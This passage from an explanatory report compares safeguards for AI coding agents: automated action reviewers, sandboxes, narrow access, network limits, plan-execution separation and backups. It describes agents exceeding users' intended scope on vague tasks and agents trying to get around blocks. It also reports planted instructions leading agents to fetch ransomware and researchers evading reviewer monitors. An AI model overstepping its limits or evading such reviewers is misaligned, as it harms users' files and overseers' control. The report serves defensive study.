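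The combined figure probably makes the new version look slightly better than it is, because it includes some attacks Anthropic had worked on. On the unseen attacks alone, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new version's miss rate on them would be about 8%. This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. As Anthropic points out, the results don't give a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

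Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closer to ordinary use. In the sessions from May and June, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a 10-point scale, about the level of deleting records from a working company database. Manual approval also had a higher rate of harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

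But users chose their own modes. Auto mode was still a preview, and Anthropic advised people to use it in isolated environments. If users followed that advice, the agent could reach fewer important systems, so they would probably have suffered less serious harm even if the reviewer had done nothing. People may also have kept manual approval for their most delicate work.

The selection of sessions could also bias the result. If the safety systems flagged some auto mode sessions for dangerous attempts that the reviewer then blocked, those sessions would lower auto mode's rate of harm. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it examined in each mode. The comparison suggests auto mode was no worse than manual approval in practice, but it can't show that the reviewer caused the whole difference.

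### OpenAI's results

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's experience with its own reviewer. With it, Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions need approval to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of them and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way after four of the refusals, so only three reach the user.

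The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. It caught 99.3% of artificial cases involving planted instructions, but that figure covers only running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the rate fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Ransomware could belong in either group, because the agent has to run outside code, which then tampers with files.

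They also say that OpenAI's own testers sometimes misled the reviewer, and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee of security.

### Why the rates can't be multiplied

In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol without a reviewer followed 19.03% of planted instructions. At that rate, 1,000 planted instructions would lead it to propose about 190 harmful actions. As a rough estimate, a person who catches 13.6% of those actions would let about 164 through, while an automatic reviewer that catches 89% would let about 21 through.

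Strictly, this calculation isn't valid. The correct formula is

*P*(harm) = *P*(agent proposes the action) × *P*(approval, given that the agent proposed it).

The 13.6% and the 89% come from openly dangerous commands, not from actions that a deceived agent proposed. The planted instructions that succeed against an agent are probably the ones that look most like part of its task, so they could also mislead a person or an automatic reviewer. Both might then let through more harmful actions than calculated.

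The Trajectory Labs evaluation provides a partial check on the estimate of 21 successful attacks per 1,000, because it also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time, or about 58 times per 1,000. The gap is not surprising, because OpenAI's reviewer is a different system from the one that caught 89%. The reviewer also may not account for the whole fall from 190 to 58, because the unreviewed mode also removes the sandbox. The evaluation provides no check on the 164, because it didn't include people approving the agent's actions.

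That evaluation revealed little about Anthropic's own reviewer, but The Decoder notes that Claude Opus 5 had a perfect record in the browser scenarios only with auto mode on. This suggests that the reviewer or the scan helped there.

### What a reviewer can't know

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the first independent evaluation of auto mode, carried out in April. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague tasks, such as clearing up old files without saying exactly which ones. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have meant. More than a third of the changes the agent made never reached the reviewer, because auto mode exempts routine work inside the project. Of the changes that did reach it, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

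Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose tasks with unclear limits. A November study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It tested three coding agents' reviewers on the same tasks. Claude Code's reviewer wrongly approved 13 of 24 excessive actions, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and that of Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 28 of 35. In samples of this size, the reviewers were not detectably more likely to block excessive actions than legitimate ones.

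But 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke a rule that wasn't in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. For example, the user was supposed to want only their own files deleted but hadn't said so. The researchers then added one sentence stating the limits to each request and had the reviewers judge those actions again.

| Reviewer | Excessive actions approved: vague request | Excessive actions approved: limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked: vague request | Legitimate actions blocked: limits stated |
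|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Chance accounts for some of the variation between runs. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 excessive actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. Stating the limits has a much larger effect than this variation. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed an excessive action.

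The user has an advantage here, because they know what they meant even if they never wrote it down. Anthropic's experiment couldn't measure this advantage, since its testers judged commands that would be dangerous in almost any project.

Stronger models didn't solve the problem. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 Sol approved 82 of the 84 excessive actions, while the smaller model that Codex normally uses approved 77. Yang and colleagues tested several models with a common procedure and found that letting the reviewer read tool results made little difference when requests were vague, but reduced misses from 9% to 2% when the request stated its limits. Anthropic's decision to withhold these results therefore has a drawback, but it may still be justified, because the study involved honest mistakes and an attacker could put text into the same results.

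According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode follows limits the user sets in conversation, but it can lose them when Claude Code condenses a long session. To guarantee a limit, Anthropic recommends blocking the action with a rule in the settings.

### Commands that don't show their effects

Even a reviewer that knows exactly what the user wants may not know what a command will do. A command often just starts a program, and the reviewer may learn nothing about that program from the command's wording. Cherny's altered skill posed the same problem because Claude never read the downloaded ransomware.

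*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several reviewers on 682 programming tasks, about 40% of which included planted instructions. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step and in 14.8% with auto mode. The paper's own system runs each command in an isolated environment first, shows the reviewer what changed, and undoes the changes if the reviewer refuses. This reduced harm to 6.7%. Replacing only the reviewer in Claude Code reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%.

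In this test, the reviewer ran on an OpenAI model and the agent on a Chinese one, which is not quite the auto mode that customers use. The 14.8% is therefore better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's usual reviewer. A trial run also can't undo anything that leaves the isolated environment, and Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to their system. Still, the results suggest that reviewers would do better if they judged effects as well as commands.

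*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured which actions a safeguard would allow if the agent proposed them, even if the agent never does. It tested auto mode and four research systems on thousands of actions that a task did not need, giving more weight to the more harmful ones. On a scale from 0 (allows none) to 1 (allows all), auto mode scored 0.30, and the standard versions of the other four scored between 0.08 and 0.13.

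Auto mode reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed by only 3.4 percentage points, while some of the stricter systems reduced it by more than 20. But one of the stricter systems, Progent, which writes a list of permitted actions for each task, scored 0.10 and didn't reduce the share at all when it used the same model as auto mode. A strict system therefore doesn't have to interfere with legitimate work. The comparison is approximate because Sharma and colleagues scored auto mode on fewer actions than the others, as its agent did not always propose the action they wanted to test.

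### Who produced the evidence

Most of the favourable evidence for auto mode comes from tests that Anthropic ran, took part in or commissioned, and Anthropic published the results. Willison wrote in August that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation.

The independent studies since then have been less favourable, partly because they used harder cases. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in August the researcher Rehberger got past auto mode in three or four of five attempts, with an attack that was not in Trajectory Labs' set.

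### Shared blind spots

Auto mode's reviewer normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, so one Claude model is usually checking another. Models with similar training may make similar mistakes. Hiding the attacker's text from the reviewer reduces this risk, but doesn't help if both models misjudge the action itself.

Using a reviewer from another company may not be enough. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models from several developers review code that rested on false assumptions. The lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, while the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. None could tell wrong programs from correct ones well enough to serve as the check. Judging whether code is correct is different from recognising a dangerous command, and probably harder, so this is only indirect evidence about reviewers like auto mode's.

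Adding a person doesn't necessarily remove the blind spots either. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes an engineer at a small financial company who had an agent review code and then checked its findings. A person who does this can catch the agent's false alarms but may never look at what the agent overlooked.

### Will anyone still be watching?

A reviewer that handles nearly every request could make people more attentive to the few that remain, or it could lead them to think they no longer need to look. No study has yet compared these effects. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, gives some reason to worry about the second. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and there was no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. The survey can't show that the freedom caused the lighter review, since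 some developers may do both because they trust agents more.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how Kai, who works at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in on them when needed. But when Claude Code reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches back to manual approval and reads each review before it goes out.

Anthropic similarly still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. Someone responsible for a live system has more reason than a paid tester to read a request, and may know things about the system that the automatic reviewer can't see. Users can follow this advice without giving up auto mode by setting a rule that makes Claude Code ask them about particular actions and leaves the rest to the reviewer.

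## What limits the damage if the agent and the approval both fail?

Suppose a false error report has deceived a developer's agent, the developer or an automatic reviewer has approved the harmful command, and the ransomware has started. How much the developer loses depends on which files the program can change and whether good copies exist elsewhere. Safeguards at this stage don't depend on anyone recognising the deception. For example, an operating system can deny a program access to a folder regardless of what the agent believed about the program. The Frontier Model Forum lists sandboxing and tightly limited access rights among the "established, deterministic" controls available to organisations that deploy agents.

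### What an ordinary user account can reach

Ransomware running under an ordinary user account usually can't change the operating system's files or another user's documents. But it can encrypt the user's own documents, photos and code without administrator rights, and these are most of the files people would pay to recover.

The account often has access to files stored outside the computer. An office may keep its work on a shared drive, which appears to each employee as another folder, and a program that can save files there can also encrypt them. One deceived agent could then lock a whole department out of its files, including people who have never used an agent. Cloud storage that synchronises with a local folder carries a similar risk, because the software uploads the encrypted versions and copies them to the user's other devices. Many services keep earlier versions for a while, which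 helps if the attacker can't delete those too.

Agents also hold passwords and access keys for services that never appear as folders, such as a company database. A malicious program that finds a key can use it as the agent would. The damage an agent could do therefore depends on the keys on the computer as well as the files.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox can be a container or virtual machine on the user's own computer, or a temporary machine in the cloud. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, recommends all of these for coding agents. The developer typically gives the sandbox access to one project folder. Ransomware in the sandbox can encrypt that project, but not the developer's family photos or shared drive. If the project also has a remote copy that the agent can't overwrite, the developer loses only the work since the last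 upload.

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and remedies, goes further and recommends resetting or destroying the sandbox after each tool call. This removes any program an attacker left behind to run later. It would also remove components that the next step of a repair needs, so resetting after each task may be more practical.

A sandbox limits ransomware to the files its owner shares with it, so a developer who shares the whole home folder to avoid choosing what to include restores most of the ransomware's reach. Approval can also let actions run outside the sandbox, and in OpenAI's illustration, the automatic reviewer granted nearly all such requests. If the ransomware is among the approved actions, the sandbox doesn't contain it. The sandbox's protection therefore still depends partly on somebody recognising the deception.

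A sandbox takes time to set up and limits what the agent can do. Tools that work on the developer's computer may be missing inside the sandbox, and some jobs can't be done in one at all. For example, an agent can't sort the user's photos without access to them.

### Narrow and short-lived access

The principle of least privilege is to give each person or program only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, illustrates what happens without it. An organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and, to reduce friction, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It checks these permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker can now change contracts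 and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent taking these actions.

Ransomware using an agent's access can't encrypt a shared drive that the agent can only read, though it could still copy the contents. Giving that access an expiry time does little against encryption, which may take only minutes, but it prevents a ransomware group from using a stolen key months later. The guidance recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. It also recommends checking permission at each request, since an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

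Someone has to work out what access each task needs, which is especially hard to predict for repairs. If the estimate is too low, the agent stops halfway and the user has to grant more. One person can do a simple version of this by running the agent under a separate account that can open the current project and little else, though the account's access still needs some updating as projects change.

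### Limits on network destinations

An organisation can let an agent's environment connect only to approved addresses, or block all connections when a task needs none, as the OWASP cheat sheet advises. In Tenet Security's tests and in Cherny's altered skill, the harmful program came from the internet. A list that excluded its source would have stopped the download, even if the agent was deceived and the reviewer was careless. The same limit makes data theft harder, because stolen files can be sent only to approved addresses.

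A network limit doesn't stop encryption once the program is on the computer, and a program that arrives inside a project the user has already downloaded needs no connection. Coding agents also can't do much without sites that distribute software from millions of developers, so the list of allowed sites may have to include them, even though an attacker can publish there too.

In everyday use, an agent can't open the manual for an unfamiliar component until someone adds the manual's website to the list. If that takes a day, users will ask for a longer list, which protects them less.

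### Separating reading from acting

The safeguards so far limit what a harmful program can do. Another approach is to prevent planted text from starting one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six designs that enforce some version of this rule.

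One design suits a user who wants an agent to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate model examines each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice. Hidden instructions in a malicious file can make the model count it as an invoice, but a yes-or-no answer can't carry an instruction to open other files or run a program.

CaMeL, the best-known system of this general kind, divides the work between two models (Debenedetti and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025).

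1. The first model sees the user's request but no outside material. It writes a short program that sets out the steps.
2. The second model reads the outside material and has no tools. It can extract an address or format some text.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and inserts the second model's answers where they belong. The first model never reads them.

If the user asked the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the first model would write a program that reads the calendar, has the second model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss. Text planted in a calendar entry could change what the email says, but it could not add a step that downloads ransomware.

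Such systems also label their data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain the rules. Data is either trusted (*T*) or untrusted (*U*), and anything derived from two items *x* and *y* takes the more restrictive of their labels:

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*), so *T* ⊔ *U* = *U*

A consequential action can go ahead only if the decision to take it rests entirely on trusted data. This rule would block a command to run ransomware if the command came from an error report. Labels can also record who may read something, which makes it harder to trick an agent into sending files to a stranger. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carl.

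Repairs are difficult for this approach because they often depend on what the error report says. In CaMeL, as Kolluri and colleagues describe it, the plan can't depend on anything the tools return, so the agent could not take any new repair step from the report, genuine or false. FIDES, a related system, lets the agent read the report but restricts what the agent may do afterwards.

A fixed plan also leaves a gap. If it already includes installing whichever component the report recommends, the attacker can choose the component. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states formally that planted text can't add an action but can make an answer wrong, and that the plan will use that answer. *PlanGuard* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own design. When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in an email, the isolated planner can confirm that the user wanted to pay something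 but has no independent way to check the amount.

### What the separation costs

Kolluri and colleagues report that designs of this kind reduced the share of completed tasks by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. They cite the CaMeL paper and one other for this figure, so it isn't a measurement of CaMeL alone.

Kolluri and colleagues also think the comparison is unfair, because the protected agents had to finish without any human help, while the unprotected ones in effect had unlimited approvals. They propose measuring both kinds of agent by the number of tasks completed with at most *k* human interventions. By their measures, basic labelling reduced the number of approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their own design, Prudentia, reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. This is a real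 benefit if approval fatigue is a large part of the problem.

Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it asks the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once and the agent does all ten. But if the document is a false error report, one mistaken approval marks it as trusted and allows every step that follows. The researchers counted approvals without any attacks and assumed that users would grant them, so their results don't show how often users would vouch for a malicious document.

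According to *ROPE* (2026), however, a system called PFI completed only about a third as many tasks as an unprotected agent on another benchmark, AgentDyn. PFI treats each source as always trusted or always untrusted, so it blocks steps that come from outside material even when the user wanted the agent to follow them. ROPE decides what to trust based on the user's request, and its developers report that this recovers the lost usefulness.

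*INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified imitation of CaMeL and a version of Progent, which works from a list of permitted actions. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also lowered the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured, although it hadn't lowered usefulness in one of the Ajar comparisons. *INFUSE* limits its conclusions to its own adaptations, which filtered an existing agent's commands instead of rebuilding the agent. The result is therefore weak evidence against CaMeL itself, but it suggests that a company can't count on the same protection from a simplified version attached to its existing agent.

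Separation works best when someone can write down the steps before the agent reads anything, as with processing invoices. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents that rely on the current kind of language model can offer reliable safety guarantees.

### Checking skills and other add-ons

Kolluri and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy. A malicious skill breaks that assumption, so separating reading from acting does not remove the need to check what the user installs.

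A marketplace scan can detect known malware or suspicious code in a particular version of a skill, which helps against mass campaigns such as the one on ClawHub. But a clean result means only that the scanner found nothing in that version on that day. A scan can't determine what the skill will download later or how an agent will interpret its instructions during a particular task, which is why Air Security's test skill passed every scanner.

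OWASP also recommends digital signatures, which show who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is safe. In the Amazon Q incident, Amazon's own release process distributed the malicious code, so the code could have carried a genuine signature.

The OWASP cheat sheet suggests keeping a copy of each tool's definition and comparing it with later versions, which would reveal a change made after the user's approval. But an unchanged skill can still fetch new instructions from a website. The cheat sheet also advises blocking very new software packages and being suspicious of any less than 30 days old. This rule would probably have stopped the packages in Pandex's experiment, because the researchers had only just published them. But it would also delay urgent security fixes, and an attacker could wait out the 30 days.

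An agent may choose a tool poorly even without a malicious instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and recommend a standard format for descriptions that avoids persuasive language. They also want organisations to keep a list of approved tools and versions, and to re-check it regularly. A large company can employ someone to do this, but a designer who wants one skill for making animated images probably can't judge its code, and may have little to judge it by except its popularity, which attackers can fake.

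### Backups

If every other safeguard fails, a good backup can reduce the loss to the work done since the last copy. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its tests and still depend on credentials whose theft would make recovery impossible. A backup is safe from ransomware only if nothing on the infected computer can change or delete it.

| Where the copy is | What ransomware with the user's access could do to it |
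|---|---|
| Another folder, or a drive that stays connected | Encrypt it along with the originals |
| A synchronised cloud folder | Replace it with encrypted versions, though earlier versions may survive |
| A backup service whose password is on the computer | Delete it, if the password allows deletion |
| A disconnected drive | Nothing, until someone connects it |
| Storage that refuses changes for a fixed period | Nothing to existing copies during that period |

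A disconnected drive is cheap, but someone has to remember to connect it, and the backup is only as recent as the last time they did. Connecting it while the ransomware is still running could ruin the backup too. Unalterable storage doesn't depend on anyone remembering, but it costs more because it keeps every version until a retention period ends. That period has to be long enough for someone to notice the damage, or encrypted versions may eventually replace all the good ones.

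Restoring a company's files can take days even when the backup is sound. A backup may also turn out to be incomplete, so it helps to practise restoring a few files beforehand.

Backups don't undo data theft. Many ransomware groups copy a victim's files before encrypting them and threaten to publish the copies. A victim with good backups can resume work without paying for decryption, but the attacker still has the copies, and even a victim who pays can't confirm that they were deleted. Stolen passwords and keys also have to be replaced, because they remain valid after the computer is restored. The large criminal campaigns that used skills stole credentials instead of encrypting files, so backups would not have prevented the harm. The limits that help against theft are those on what the agent can read and where its environment can send data.

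### What official guidance recommends

The joint guidance comes from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The guidance recommends human approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting systems, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. If an agent asks to delete logs, it should wait until a person has reviewed the request.

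Besides human approval, the agencies want organisations to isolate agents, deny them write access to logs, and restrict their permissions automatically when they behave unexpectedly. They advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" and using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Many coding agents already do work that goes well beyond such tasks. The guidance also recommends ways to return a system to known-good agent behaviour, but these would not restore a user's encrypted files, so organisations would still need ordinary backups.

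In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that organisations may need live monitoring and a way to halt an agent. Programs can encrypt files so quickly that halting the agent only after a person reads an alert would often be too late. Halting the agent also may not stop a program it has already started.

OWASP pays more attention to the person giving approval. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" among the ten main risks for agents, describing how confident, polished explanations mislead people into approving harmful actions. The longer OWASP guide also warns that attackers may overwhelm reviewers. It recommends automating low-risk approvals, limiting notifications and sharing reviews among several people, while keeping explicit approval for financial, medical and administrative actions.

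The same guide suggests giving reviewers short AI-written explanations so that they can decide faster. This is hard to reconcile with the warning about polished explanations, unless the explanation comes from something the attacker's text can't influence. Hossain and colleagues attempt this with their ledger, which relies on recorded tool calls instead of the agent's account.

SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's separate 2026 list for language-model applications again ranks prompt injection first. Excessive agency, which means a system has more power to act than it needs, ranks third. OWASP (2026) says the list draws on thousands of real-world incidents. Such a ranking reflects what experts consider important, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how much any safeguard would reduce the risk.

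### Why people switch protections off

People probably switch protections off for much the same reason that they stop reading approval prompts. Both often interrupt their work but rarely prevent harm, and when they do prevent it, the user usually doesn't notice. When a network limit blocks a download, the user sees a failed task and a setting that would fix it. The download is nearly always harmless, so turning off the limit seems to have been the right decision.

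People also remove protections for a particular job. The Cursor user who lost most of a project had turned off deletion protection for a reasonable task. In the Five Eyes guidance's example of a purchasing agent, an organisation makes the same mistake.

An employer can set some limits that employees can't change, but if a limit makes the approved agent useless, they may use another one on a personal computer. Agents also often try to get around whatever blocks them. The Five Eyes agencies therefore recommend preventing agents from changing their own privileges, and OWASP advises against letting them edit their own guidance files without explicit approval.

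People are probably most likely to leave on protections that rarely interrupt them, such as automatic backups to storage that can't be altered. For other protections, making exceptions temporary may help. The guidance recommends revoking an agent's extra rights as soon as it finishes the task that needed them. A product could similarly turn a disabled protection back on after an hour unless the user objects.
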